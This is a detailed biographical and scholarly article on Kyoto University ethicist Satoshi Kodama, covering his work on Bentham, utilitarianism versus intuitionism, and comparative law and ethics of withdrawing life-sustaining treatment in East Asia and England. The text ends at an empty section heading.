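# Satoshi Kodama: Kyoto University ethicist and scholar of utilitarianism

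## Education, university posts and present role

Satoshi Kodama (児玉聡) is Professor of Ethics at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Letters. Kodama studies the history of British and American moral philosophy, especially utilitarianism and its opponents, and writes on moral problems in medicine and public health. This combination reflects Kodama's career, which went from philosophical training at Kyoto to a position in the University of Tokyo's medical school in October 2003 and back to Kyoto in April 2012.

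Utilitarianism is the view that the right acts or rules are those that produce the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. In comments on one of Kodama's books, *児玉聡『功利主義入門』へのコメント*, Eguchi (2012) lists its parts: results decide what is right, the results that count are people's happiness, and the aim is the largest total. A utilitarian health minister choosing between a new cancer drug and a vaccination campaign would estimate the total benefit of each to everyone affected and fund the one with the larger total.

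In the British debate Kodama studies, intuitionism is the view that people know some moral duties directly, and that these duties need no justification by their results. An intuitionist can call promise-breaking wrong without appealing to its consequences. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and legal reformer who first formulated utilitarianism, thought this was no standard at all. Bentham did not use the word "intuitionism", but Kodama (2009) explains in a grant application, *「功利主義ｖｓ直観主義」論争の変遷と現代倫理学における直観の方法論的意義の解明*, that Bentham dismissed the leading British moralists for treating their own approval and disapproval as the final test.

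Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as embryo research, organ transplants, the end of life, and who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone. In 2009, Kodama argued that the old opposition between utilitarians and intuitionists had, if anything, sharpened in this field. He used the example of limited health funding. A utilitarian will want to help as many patients as possible, while some critics defend a "rescue principle", which puts the particular person close to death first, whatever the cost.

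### Kyoto and Bentham

Kyoto's Department of Ethics dates from 1906, when the university opened its College of Letters. In its faculty guide, Kyoto University (2025) counts the department among the faculty's six oldest. The first chair, Kōichi Kanō, was also the college's first dean, and brought in professors from outside the academic establishment, including the novelist Rohan Kōda. Students today work mainly in either ethical theory or applied ethics but must also pay attention to the other, and the department uses the history of ethics to separate scholarship from mere opinion. Graduate students run reading circles, and students and staff hold a study camp on a single theme every summer. This description fits Kodama's own way of working fairly closely, though Kodama, as the department's professor, may have helped write it.

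Kodama took a first degree in philosophy at Kyoto, then a master's and a doctorate, and studied Bentham throughout. Bentham's works head the bibliography of the undergraduate thesis, which Kodama put online as *こだまの(説明と弁明の付いた)卒論* ("Kodama's Undergraduate Thesis, with Explanations and Excuses"). *ベンタムの死刑論* ("Bentham on the Death Penalty"), a paper from the second year of the doctoral course, is a good example of Kodama's method. Bentham held that punishment is bad in itself because it causes pain, and that only preventing some greater harm can justify it. He wanted to abolish execution on utilitarian grounds. Kodama set out to check that argument and use it to judge the theory, since a theory that is wrong about the death penalty must be flawed.

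Nakano-Okuno, Suzuki and Kodama (2018) explain in *Review of Bart Schultz, The Happiness Philosophers*, written for the journal *Utilitas*, why a book about the lives and works of the great utilitarians needed three reviewers. Kodama's specialism included William Godwin and Bentham, Makoto Suzuki's was John Stuart Mill, and Mariko Nakano-Okuno's was Henry Sidgwick. They write that the three of them "used to constitute the Kyoto utilitarian school in Japan", which seems to describe colleagues who had divided the classic utilitarians among themselves more than a school with a shared doctrine.

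Kodama and Okuno did work together, though. In March 1998 Philip Schofield, a joint general editor of Bentham's collected works at University College London, lectured at Kyoto on why the early utilitarians rejected social contract theory. Kodama hurriedly translated the script for the audience to follow, and Okuno read the first draft and suggested changes. The department's journal, *Jissen Tetsugaku Kenkyū*, then printed a revised version as Schofield's *法実証主義と初期功利主義思想における契約説の否定*. Eight years later both contributed to a collection on utilitarianism and bioethics, Okuno with a chapter on embryo research and Kodama with one on transplants.

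Kodama left the doctoral course in March 2002 without the degree. Students in the Japanese humanities often finish the supervised years first and submit a thesis later. Kodama dates the submission to January 2006, and by then had spent more than two years in a medical school. The thesis is titled *ベンタムの功利主義の理論とその実践的含意の検討* ("An Examination of the Theory of Bentham's Utilitarianism and Its Practical Implications").

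### Medical ethics in Tokyo

From April 2002 to September 2003, Kodama held a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, officially to study Bentham's model of democracy and its relevance today. The project summaries in *ベンタムの功利主義的民主主義モデルの研究とその現代的意義の検討* (2002), from KAKEN, the public database of Japan's main public research grants (KAKENHI), cover a good deal besides democracy. In the first year he published on Bentham's case for tolerating homosexuality, on whether a liberal society should ban boxing, and on sex education. In the second he wrote a paper on political participation and gave a conference talk called "A Modest Proposal on the Chronic Organ Shortage".

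Japan urgently needed to revise its transplant law at the time. Kodama drew on Bentham's discussion of how to redistribute wealth and compared four ways of getting more organs: presuming consent unless a person has objected, rewarding donors, allowing a limited market, and making donation compulsory. He used the same procedure in the death-penalty paper.

In October 2003 Kodama became an assistant in the medical ethics department, part of the division of health sciences and nursing, at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Medicine, and in April 2007 became a lecturer. The department's textbooks suggest that a Bentham scholar was useful there for explaining ethical theory to readers with medical training, who already knew the cases but had less occasion to study the theory. Akira Akabayashi edited a multi-volume introduction to medical ethics, *入門・医療倫理*. For the first volume (2005),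 Kodama wrote the chapters on the foundations of ethics, brain death and transplantation, and the allocation of medical resources. For the second (2007), Kodama wrote the overviews of normative ethics, which studies which acts, rules or traits are right or good and why, and of metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

Akabayashi also led the department's funded projects. KAKEN's *児玉 聡* lists three in a row with Kodama on the team:

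| Years | Subject |
|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Psychological, social and ethical sides of living-donor liver transplants, in which a healthy person gives up part of the liver |
| 2006–2008 | Public health ethics, including health promotion, infectious disease and eugenics |
| 2009–2011 | Ethics consultation, the practice of advising hospital staff on hard cases |

The second of these was a young field. Kodama (2006), in *公衆衛生の倫理学(Public Health Ethics)とは何か*, found twenty books and papers in a Georgetown University database with the exact phrase "public health ethics" in the title. Kodama and Akabayashi also wrote together for English-language readers, for instance on how little oversight Japan had of scientific misconduct.

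Kodama continued to work on Bentham throughout. *ベンタムの功利主義における security 概念の検討*, a 2004 paper, defends Bentham's idea of security against readers who take it to mean order at the expense of liberty, or property at the expense of the poor. By 2009 Kodama was running a monthly Bentham reading group for younger historians of ideas and applying for 1.4 million yen over three years, mainly for books and travel, to trace the dispute between utilitarianism and intuitionism from before Bentham to the present. The budget included ten days in Britain to visit the Bentham Project in London and Oxford's centre for practical ethics. On the application form, Kodama allotted 15 percent of working time, less than a day a week, to this project in the history of ethics, the subject of Kodama's training. Another grant was allotted 5 percent, and all other research and teaching 80 percent.

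Some of the teaching went well beyond medicine. Kodama (2011) began an ethics lecture at Tokyo that October with a scene from the film *Edward Scissorhands*. You find a suitcase full of money in the street and nobody is about. Do you keep it, buy presents for the people you love, give it to the poor, or take it to the police? (Edward, a loyal friend, goes for the presents.)

On 1 October 2011 the Japanese Society for Ethics awarded Kodama its Watsuji Prize. Kyoto University's database entry, *児玉 聡*, gives the date of the award but doesn't name the winning work. It was almost certainly *功利と直観* ("Utility and Intuition"), a history of British and American ethical thought that resulted from the 2009 grant. The book was published in November 2010 and was the only one Kodama had written alone by the time of the award.

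### Return to Kyoto

Kodama became associate professor at Kyoto in April 2012 and professor in April 2022. Kyoto University lists the Tokyo lectureship as lasting until September 2012, six months into the Kyoto job. But KAKEN lists Kodama at Tokyo through March 2012 and at Kyoto from the fiscal year starting that April, and a new grant hosted by Kyoto began on 1 April. March 2012 is therefore the safer date for the end of the full-time Tokyo post. The September date could be an error, or Kodama may have remained affiliated with Tokyo in some way for one more term.

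Kodama concluded in his final report on the Tokyo project, *科学研究費助成事業（科学研究費補助金）研究成果報告書* (2012), that utilitarianism could play an important part in bioethics, above all in public health ethics. The report ended with an open question, how far Kant's moral philosophy had influenced utilitarianism, which became the subject of his first Kyoto grant.

Over the following years Kodama continued his medical teaching, with courses in bioethics and nursing ethics for students in Kyoto's medical faculties. He also taught engineering ethics in 2021. Kyoto University's *臨床倫理入門コース* (2019) lists a two-day introduction to clinical ethics in August 2019 under the university's centre for applied philosophy and ethics. Kodama has also returned to Tokyo as a part-time teacher, with a course in medical ethics every academic year from 2022 to March 2026.

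### Present duties and grants

According to Kyoto University, Kodama was the only professor in its small ethics department in 2025. Michael Campbell was junior associate professor, and Seisuke Hayakawa, who works on the philosophy of action, was due to join as associate professor that October. In the academic year that ended in March 2026, Kodama gave the general lectures in ethics, special lectures in both terms, a year-long seminar for undergraduates and graduates, a course on reading English texts, and a seminar in the Graduate School of Medicine.

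Kodama has recently chaired the examination of three doctoral theses, on the structure of Mill's liberalism (2025), Descartes's moral philosophy (2024) and the ethics of care (2024). Only the thesis on Mill is close to Kodama's own research. According to *Satoshi Kodama's Official Website*, Kodama considers supervision requests only from people who have already been admitted to the graduate school or are recommended by a close acquaintance.

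Kodama also sits on the Kyoto University Hospital committee that reviews clinical research on drugs and other medical products. The current term runs from April 2025 to March 2027, and an earlier one ran from 2015 to 2017.

KAKEN lists 33 research projects since 2003 with Kodama as leader or member. Kodama has led eight, two of which are still running. The first of these two, from April 2024 to March 2027, is about what biographies and autobiographies of philosophers contribute to philosophical research. Kodama had already written a book about the eccentricities of Oxford philosophers, *オックスフォード哲学者奇行* (2022), and Schultz's *The Happiness Philosophers* is a group biography.

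Under the second, larger grant, Kodama is working with partners abroad to study the ethical and legal problems that arise when others help older people in East Asia make decisions. The grant runs from September 2024 to March 2030 and continues an East Asian project on end-of-life care that finished in March 2025. Kodama is also a member of a Waseda University project, due to end in March 2028, on ethical and legal standards for companies that run digital platforms.

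## Utilitarianism, intuition and who counts morally

Ethics students now usually learn that utilitarianism's main rival is deontology, the view that some acts are duties or wrongs regardless of their consequences. In *功利と直観* ("Utility and Intuition", 2010), which probably won the Watsuji Prize, Kodama treats this rivalry as the latest form of an older British dispute between utilitarians and intuitionists. Kyoto University similarly describes Kodama's research as a history of how the opposition between utilitarians and intuitionists changed. Four months before the book came out, Kodama gave a talk called "From Intuitionism to Deontology" to the Kanto branch of Japan's society for British philosophy.

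### How the quarrel changed

Early in the eighteenth century, the English clergyman Samuel Clarke compared moral truths to those of geometry. In his view, anyone who understands what a promise is can see that one ought to keep it. Bentham objected to the method of such writers, complaining that they had nothing to go on except their own approval. People with opposite intuitions have no way to settle their disagreement, but they can look for evidence if they disagree about how much pain a law will cause.

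By the middle of the nineteenth century the dispute was also political. William Whewell, the head of Trinity College, Cambridge, had published a system of intuitive morality, and John Stuart Mill attacked it in 1852. Mill charged that people who take their moral feelings as self-evident end up defending whatever their society already does. The two also disagreed about who counts morally. Whewell thought it absurd that Bentham's theory gave weight to the pleasures of animals, and Mill replied that he would happily stake the whole question on that point.

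Henry Sidgwick made the two camps much harder to tell apart. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he went through the rules of common-sense morality and found that hardly any of them stays self-evident once somebody asks about exceptions, which people tend to settle by looking at results. But he also thought that utilitarianism needs an intuition of its own, that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. G. E. Moore went further down this road in 1903. For Moore, people know by intuition what is good, and then have to work out which act produces most of it. (Kodama reviewed a Japanese translation of Moore's book in 2011.)

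The Oxford philosophers H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross kept the other half of intuitionism, the belief in separate duties that need no justification by their results. In 1930 C. D. Broad, at Cambridge, sorted ethical theories into "teleological" and "deontological" ones, and his terms gradually became standard. When the American philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, he used "intuitionism" for any theory with several basic principles and no rule for ranking them, and called his own theory deontological. Kodama criticised Rawls from the utilitarian side in a talk in November 2010. In 2013 he published a paper on the "priority of the right over the good", the idea that no gain in welfare can justify breaking the principles of justice.

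The change of name also changed what was in dispute. "Intuitionism" describes how people know their duties, and Bentham attacked that account. "Deontology" describes only what the duties are like, so a deontologist may defend them by appeal to reason, a contract or God. Immanuel Kant, whom textbooks now present as the standard deontologist, took no part in the British debate. In 2011, the year before his Kyoto grant on Kant began, Kodama gave a talk to the International Society for Utilitarian Studies titled "Up against whom? Kant vs. Utilitarianism".

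### Breaking a promise to do more good

Ross illustrated the dispute with an example. Suppose you have promised to do something for Anna that would bring her 1,000 units of good, but you could instead do something for Ben, to whom you have promised nothing, that would bring him 1,001. If everything else is equal, a utilitarian who judges each act by its results has to say that you should break the promise. Ross thought this was plainly wrong because keeping a promise matters in itself, and one extra unit of good isn't enough to justify breaking it.

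Ross did not think a promise had infinite weight. If Ben is bleeding by the roadside and Anna is only expecting you for coffee, the duty to help Ben outweighs the promise to Anna. But Ross had no formula for how much good, between one extra unit and saving a life, is enough to outweigh a promise, so one has to judge. Bentham would have asked whose judgement should count.

Utilitarians usually reply that "everything else is equal" removes most of what matters about promises. Anna has made plans, and she will trust you less next time. If these effects reduce well-being by 50 units, breaking the promise yields 951 units and keeping it yields 1,000. This reply works less well for a secret promise to someone who has since died. Rule utilitarians can answer that case too. They ask which rule would produce the most well-being if people generally followed it. That rule is surely some version of "keep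 your promises except in emergencies", so you should keep the promise even if doing so loses a unit of well-being. The standing objection is that somebody who cares about well-being has no reason to follow the rule when breaking it does more good.

A Kantian doesn't add anything up. If everyone broke promises whenever they saw a slightly better use of their time, a promise would no longer assure anyone of anything, so nobody can will that policy for everyone. All of them would usually tell you to go to Anna's.

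### *Introduction to Utilitarianism* and Eguchi's criticism

Kodama (2018) described himself as working on ethics from a utilitarian standpoint in a review of Kaori Karasawa's *なぜ心を読みすぎるのか*, a book on the psychology of how people judge one another. His short paperback for beginners, *功利主義入門* ("Introduction to Utilitarianism", July 2012), sets out that standpoint.

Part of the book follows a character called J-mi (J美) as she reads Bentham. She notices that she and her friends do what they enjoy and avoid what hurts, and concludes that pleasure and pain should count when people decide what to do. Since she lives among other people, their happiness must count as well as her own. On this view, living ethically means making people happy as far as one can, and politics has the same aim.

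The book then discusses a notorious case from William Godwin, the eighteenth-century radical. A fire breaks out, and you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books will benefit thousands, or the chambermaid, who is your mother. Godwin chose the archbishop. In response, Kodama introduces two gentler versions of utilitarianism, rule and indirect, on which people often do more good by following ordinary attachments than by calculating. The resulting theory keeps a very simple ultimate standard but leaves room for everyday rules and loyalties.

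Kodama considers the three usual answers to what happiness is: pleasure, getting what one wants, and having things that are objectively good for one. Each has problems. Getting what one wants is a difficult standard because people want things that will happen only after their death, a person with Alzheimer's disease may once have wanted things that no longer mean anything to them, and some people have learned to want very little. Kodama remarks that objective goods such as health only provide the basis on which a person can become happy, and Eguchi agrees.

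Eguchi, then at Kyoto Women's University, commented on the book in August 2012, within weeks of its publication. He and Kodama had both contributed to the 2006 collection on utilitarianism and bioethics, so he was a sympathetic critic. He assessed the book against a table of the theory's attractions and the standard objections to it. He thought it did well on clarity, and he liked its use of the history of public health, which shows utilitarians improving people's lives and lets Kodama confront the charge that they would bully people for their own good.

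The table has gaps, though. The words "rights" and "justice" hardly occur in the book, apart from a light treatment of natural rights in the fifth chapter, which also discusses unequal distribution. Eguchi found nothing on whether wrongdoers deserve punishment. The book also doesn't discuss whether to maximise total or average happiness, which matters a good deal for population policy because adding moderately happy people can raise the total and lower the average. Kodama knew the material on rights and punishment well. He had written on Bentham and the death penalty before publishing a paper on Bentham's attack on natural rights in 2002, so the omissions were probably due to space or emphasis.

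Eguchi's complaint about foundations is more serious. J-mi moves from the fact that people pursue pleasure to the claim that pleasure is what ought to count, and Eguchi suspects a textbook fallacy. J-mi then considers what to tell someone uninterested in ethics who asks why they should care about everyone's happiness, and answers that good laws can make such people behave. Eguchi points out that this tells a legislator how to manage people but doesn't give the person who asked a reason to care. He would have liked at least the short argument he associates with the Australian philosopher Peter Singer: everyone wants their own happiness, morality has to apply universally, and so everyone's happiness should be increased.

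That criticism of the passage seems right, though the short argument has a gap too, since an egoist can universalise by agreeing that everybody should look after themselves. Kodama does not appear to have replied to Eguchi in print. He returned to justice in *正義論* ("Theories of Justice", 2019), a textbook with three co-authors, for which he wrote a chapter called "Is Increasing Happiness Justice?" and another on the death penalty.

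### A million deaths and one

For a utilitarian, a million deaths are a million times worse than one, if each death is equally bad and the effects on survivors are set aside, but hardly anybody feels that way. Kodama addressed this problem in a refereed 2009 paper, *百万人の死は、一人の死の何倍悪いか* ("How Many Times Worse Are a Million Deaths Than One?"). According to its subtitle, the paper is about the implications of recent empirical research on moral psychology for utilitarianism.

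Psychologists had by then measured something close to this gap. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate any of the five dollars they had just earned. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The experiment measured how much people gave, not how bad they would say a famine was.

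In notes from May 2007 for the Bentham reading group, Kodama summarised Marc Hauser's proposal that humans have a "moral organ", modelled on the language faculty. A year later he did the same for the first chapter of *Experiments in Ethics* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah argues there that psychology must matter to ethics, since there is no point in making rules that people are psychologically unable to follow. Kodama adds in an aside that ethics has concentrated on how people should think and neglected how they actually think.

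Results like these raise the question, posed by Caviola and Greene in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, of whether the theory or the intuition is at fault when the two clash. A utilitarian can treat the flat response to large numbers as a mistake and trust the arithmetic. A critic can answer that a morality no one is able to feel is unsuited to humans. Kodama's 2012 book leans toward the first view. According to Eguchi, its seventh chapter uses neuroscience to attack people's reliance on moral intuitions, then considers how to get people to act on the duty to help others.

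Eguchi thought this step "abnormal". Kodama had asked how utilitarianism should respond to a new picture of human beings, and answered that we should use this picture to make people more utilitarian. He hadn't considered revising the theory. Eguchi also found the contrast between reason and emotion too crude, and recommended the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who traces morality to about five separate evolved concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this view, the appeal of utilitarianism may itself come from the intuitions of care and fairness, with fairness leading us to extend our care for the vulnerable to all of humanity, or to every animal that can feel.

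If so, attacks on intuition are risky for utilitarians. The same difficulty comes up in evolutionary ethics. Kodama studied the field under two grants between 2015 and 2021 and translated an introduction to it by Scott James. In a review of the translation, Susumu Morimura (2019), of Hitotsubashi University, observed that if our ways of thinking evolved, this seems to undermine claims to objective truth in areas like morality, where people disagree widely and proof is hard to find. A utilitarian who uses that argument against intuitions about promises or mothers in burning houses has to explain why it doesn't also undermine the intuition that everyone's happiness counts equally.

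### Toleration and Mill's *On Liberty*

Kodama's early work on toleration concerns another old worry, that a theory which adds up happiness will let majorities oppress minorities. His 2003 paper *功利主義による寛容の基礎づけ* ("Grounding Toleration in Utilitarianism") draws on Bentham's case for tolerating homosexuality, written when English courts could hang men for it. Bentham saw no harm in the acts, since the participants were willing and enjoyed them. He rejected other people's disgust as a reason for punishment, because the same reasoning could justify burning heretics.

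But disgust is unpleasant, and it is hard to see how a utilitarian can leave it out of the calculation. If a million people each suffer slightly from knowing that two men live together, their total suffering could outweigh the harm of punishing the two men. The best reply is probably that the disgust rests on a prejudice that would fade under a tolerant law, while the penalty destroys lives. Toleration then depends on how people adapt, and someone who believes in rights will want a more secure justification.

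The same issue returned in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, when the judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society may use criminal law to protect its shared morality and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart opposed him. Kodama reconsidered their debate in a 2010 paper. Hart drew on Mill's principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Kodama published a paperback guide to that book, *ミル『自由論』の歩き方*, in December 2024. Mill insisted that he was defending liberty on grounds of utility, without appealing to abstract rights. Whether utility can support so strict a principle is still the main question about the book, and in his writing on smoking Kodama is partly trying to find out what the principle permits.

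### Practical ethics and the Oxford philosophers

*実践・倫理学* ("Practice and Ethics", 2020) teaches ethics through problems, beginning with the death penalty, euthanasia and vegetarianism and going on to the duty to do good, the value of motives, and law and morality. Each chapter examines the possible positions and reaches a provisional, realistic conclusion. Yusuke Nagato (2021), reviewing the book for the journal *社会と倫理*, found it painful to read because it was almost exactly the textbook he had hoped to write. He most valued Kodama's insistence on checking whether a moral position rests on a "good reason", a habit he would teach alongside the history of theories or even before it. Nagato was unlikely to review the book harshly, because he admits that he has been learning from Kodama's work, including the glossary on Kodama's website, since he was a student.

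The debate over embryos, like the one over vegetarianism, raises the question of whose interests count. Kodama and Akabayashi wrote a chapter on the Japanese controversy over the moral and legal status of embryos for a 2010 volume on stem cells. The chapter's title describes the embryo as neither a "person" nor a "thing".

Kodama also wrote a book on Oxford philosophers, *オックスフォード哲学者奇行* (2022). Prichard and Ross worked at Oxford, and much of the later argument over utilitarianism took place there. Kodama was already interested in the subject in 2008, when he dwelt in his notes on Appiah on Elizabeth Anscombe, the Oxford philosopher who in 1958 dismissed nearly all English moral philosophy. She called Sidgwick dull and vulgar, and said that Kant's idea of making laws for oneself was like calling each of one's decisions a majority vote, always carried by one to nil. Her more serious argument,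 which counts against both intuitionists and utilitarians, was that the moral "ought" had outlived the belief in a divine lawgiver that once gave it sense, as if people had kept using the word "criminal" after abolishing criminal law.

### Singer and the distant poor

In 2014 Kodama and Ryoko Ishikawa published a Japanese translation of Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Singer starts from a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by must wade in, even at the cost of a good pair of shoes. His argument then runs:

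1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By giving to aid agencies you can prevent such suffering and death without giving up anything nearly as important.
4. So if you don't give, you are doing something wrong.

None of the premises mentions the greatest total happiness, and many people who reject utilitarianism accept all of them in the case of the pond. The second premise is the difficult one because there is always another child to help. After each gift you could give again, until your own sacrifices become nearly as important as what they prevent, and few people give anywhere near that much. Singer's critics say that nearness or a fair share of the burden must limit the duty, but Singer holds that distance makes no difference to how much a child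 matters.

The third premise is factual. Kodama also worked on the 2018 Japanese edition of Singer's original essay on the subject, *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. In the foreword, Bill and Melinda Gates write that about 20 percent of the world's children died before the age of five in 1960, 10 percent in 1990, and not much more than 5 percent at the time of writing. That still meant 6.3 million deaths a year, mostly from preventable or treatable illnesses such as diarrhoea, pneumonia and malaria. The Gateses take the decline as evidence that aid works. It is some evidence, but incomes and schooling also rose over those decades, and the figures alone don't show how much of the decline was due to aid.

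Kodama doesn't necessarily endorse the arguments he translates, and he has also translated a rival one. In 2007 he published a Japanese version of an essay by Thomas Pogge, who argues that rich countries help cause severe poverty through the international rules they uphold. If Pogge is right, their first duty to the poor is to stop harming them, a duty that most deontologists already accept.

### Projects on AI

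Kodama has had a supporting part in two projects that deal with AI. KAKEN lists him as one of eight co-investigators on a study of the bioethics of medical AI, which Ryuichi Ida of Shiga University led from July 2020 to March 2025. In its report for the 2023 fiscal year, the group argued that protecting personal data would not be enough as medical uses of AI spread. It also asked who is liable for a wrong diagnosis and what leaving a patient's treatment to a machine means for human dignity. KAKEN doesn't attribute any of these points to Kodama in particular. The other project is the Waseda study of digital platforms, led by Megumu Yokono, which KAKEN files under AI ethics and data ethics, among other keywords. Kyoto University's list of Kodama's papers, talks and books, as of January 2026, contains no title on AI or its moral standing.

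## Medical ethics and decisions at the end of life

Much of Kodama's work in medical ethics concerns forgoing life-sustaining treatment, either by not starting it (withholding) or by stopping it (withdrawing). Japan has no law on the subject, so Kodama has often compared the country with others. Such comparisons soon lead to a debate about whether Asia needs its own bioethics.

### Asian bioethics

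People who think Western bioethics is not enough for Asia often start from the role of the family. Western bioethics leaves the final decision to the individual patient, whereas some patients in East Asia would rather leave it to their relatives and doctor. In *Is There a Global Bioethics?*, Stonington and Ratanakul (2006) used the example of Thailand, where universal health care puts so many dying people on ventilators that the machines have become one of the system's largest costs. They concluded that Western bioethics is not enough to settle the resulting conflicts. According to *Asian Bioethics Revisited*, many in Japan have made a similar claim about organ transplants.

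Akabayashi, Kodama and Slingsby examined this idea in *Is Asian Bioethics Really the Solution?* (2008), when all three were at the University of Tokyo. They start from the American philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who compared Japanese and American standards of informed consent in a 1997 book and rejected the relativist view that each culture's standards are right for that culture. Their title suggests they also doubted an Asian solution. Akabayashi is clearer in *Autonomy in Japan* (2022), where he stresses that China, Japan and Korea differ from one another and that each contains several cultures, which makes a single Asian ethics hard to defend.

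*Forgoing life-sustaining treatment* (Tanaka, Kodama and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 survey of intensive care doctors in 16 Asian countries and regions. On average, 75 percent thought that withholding and withdrawing treatment differ ethically, but the share ranged from 41 percent in Singapore to 90 percent in Pakistan. Japan (71 percent), Korea (79 percent) and Taiwan (80 percent) were fairly close together, so there may be something like an East Asian view among doctors.

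### One patient on a ventilator

A woman with motor neurone disease (MND), which gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, must eventually decide whether to use a ventilator. If she declines, her doctors withhold treatment and she dies, but a ventilator may keep her alive for years. Three years after accepting it, when she can communicate only with her eyes, she might ask her doctors to turn it off. If they agree, they withdraw treatment.

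Whether doctors withhold a ventilator or withdraw it, the patient has refused it, the disease stops her breathing, and the doctors know that she will die. Under most Western guidance, there is no morally significant difference between the two, and doctors may withdraw a treatment whenever they could have withheld it. English law took a similar position in 1993, when the House of Lords classed stopping Anthony Bland's tube feeding as an omission. Bland was a young man left in a vegetative state by the Hillsborough stadium disaster.

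The main objection is that turning off a machine is plainly an act. Some Japanese legal scholars accept that withholding treatment is an omission, but not that withdrawing it is. This distinction seems to depend heavily on how the machine works. If a ventilator stopped every 24 hours unless somebody restarted it, leaving it off would be an omission, and the patient would still die.

Kodama gave a talk on the ethics of the distinction in December 2006, and Kyoto University lists another, from August 2015, on withdrawal and the difference between acts and omissions. In the 2020 paper, he and his co-authors describe how the distinction harms patients, without declaring either side right. Japanese doctors generally respect a patient's refusal to start ventilation. Once it has started, getting anyone to stop it is almost impossible, and a doctor who did so for an MND patient would very likely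 face prosecution. Yet between 24.5 and 45.9 percent of Japanese MND patients, depending on the study, go on a ventilator through an opening in the windpipe, which may be the highest rate in the world.

So the woman has to decide whether to go on a ventilator before she knows what living on one is like, and once she is on it she can never come off. If she would have liked to try it for a year, she may well refuse it altogether and die sooner because of a practice meant to protect life.

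In interviews from 2006 and 2007, Japanese emergency physicians gave several reasons for not withdrawing treatment: possible prosecution and press coverage, the family's feelings, the patient's remaining chance of recovery, and their own sense that stopping a ventilator is an act that shortens life. Only the last reason is about withdrawal itself. Tanaka and colleagues think a legal framework may have to take such feelings into account, whether or not the philosophical argument supports them.

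### Japan, Korea, Taiwan and England

Doctors have reason to fear prosecution. In 1995 a court convicted a doctor at Tokai University Hospital of murder. He had stopped a dying cancer patient's treatment and then injected potassium chloride, which stops the heart. In 1998 a doctor in Kawasaki removed a patient's breathing tube at the family's request and had a nurse inject a muscle relaxant. The Supreme Court upheld her homicide conviction in 2009. Both doctors had used a drug, but the courts also considered the withdrawal of treatment. The Tokai court said in passing that doctors may stop treatment only if the patient is beyond recovery and close to death, and wants it to stop, though the family may speak for a patient who can't. In the Kawasaki case, the lower courts found that removing the tube was itself illegal because it met neither condition. In 2006 the press reported that two surgeons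 at Imizu Municipal Hospital had taken seven terminally ill patients off ventilators. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009 for lack of evidence, which left the law as unclear as before.

In the year the Imizu story broke, Kodama, Akabayashi and Shoichi Maeda published a proposal on how Japan should handle the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. The government issued a guideline in 2007, after Kodama and two colleagues had commented on the draft. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare had been convening study groups on the subject since 1987, according to its *Guideline Commentary* (2018). The current version, the ministry's *Guideline on the decision-making process for medical and nursing care* (2018), bases care at the last stage of life on the patient's own decision, reached after full discussion with a team of professionals. The team should repeat the discussion, since people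 change their minds.

The 2020 paper compares this guideline with the rules in Korea, Taiwan and England. Its five authors came from all four places or had worked on them, and they reviewed laws, guidelines and newspaper reports, many of which exist only in the local language. They looked at when a patient counts as terminal, what the family may decide, and what force an advance directive has. (An advance directive is a person's instructions for a time when they can no longer decide.)

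| | Main rules | Who may forgo treatment | When the patient cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ministry guideline, no statute | Patients at the "last stage of life", which the guideline does not define | The care team decides in light of the family's wishes |
| Korea | Statute, fully in force since 2018 | Patients whose death is imminent | Two relatives can attest to the patient's wishes; otherwise all the relevant relatives must agree |
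| Taiwan | A statute of 2000 and a second in force since 2019 | Terminal patients and, with an advance directive, some others, such as those in an irreversible coma | One close relative can consent for a terminal patient |
| England | Mental Capacity Act 2005, case law and professional guidance | Any adult, terminal or not | Doctors follow a valid advance refusal or act in the patient's best interests |

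Only Japan relies on a guideline alone. The paper identifies two gaps in it: it has no criteria for the last stage of life, and it doesn't settle whether a doctor who follows it is safe from prosecution or a lawsuit. In 2008, within a year of the guideline's appearance, an ethics committee at the Kameda Medical Center approved turning off an MND patient's ventilator, but the hospital's director refused because the law was uncertain. However, one legal scholar notes that prosecutors have not charged anyone for removing a ventilator or feeding tube from a terminally ill patient since the guideline appeared. That may show that the guideline works, or that few doctors have tested it.

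The paper does not go as far as calling for a Japanese statute. It argues that lawmakers should be clear about why they are defining a terminal stage, since a definition for starting palliative care need not be the one for stopping treatment. It also warns against relying too much on families. In a 1997 Korean case, a doctor took a man off a ventilator and discharged him at the request of his wife, who cited the cost. He died minutes later. Some patients have no family, and only England has a dedicated advocacy service for them. That service received 2,132 referrals about serious medical treatment in the year to March 2014.

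The authors admit that practice in the four countries may be more alike than the rules. The abstract says that Japan, like England, allows patients who aren't terminally ill to forgo treatment, but the body says that the guideline presumably doesn't cover such patients. Kodama has since adopted the latter reading.

A group of Diet members drafted a bill in 2012 to protect doctors who follow an advance directive, but never submitted it. *Guideline-Based Approach to End-of-Life Care Decisions in Japan* (2023), by Kodama, Reina Ozeki-Hayashi, Futoshi Iwata and Miho Tanaka, reports that there was still no statute, and that the ministry's guidelines rested on the same ideas as advance directives but didn't mention them. The paper is a chapter in *Advance Directives in Asia*, whose closing chapter classes Japan as "non-regulated", along with China, Macao, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Kodama and his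 co-authors want more research on which framework would best suit Japanese culture. This differs somewhat from the doubts of 2008, though one can believe that a country's procedures should fit its habits without believing that it has its own ethics.

### The terminal-only rule

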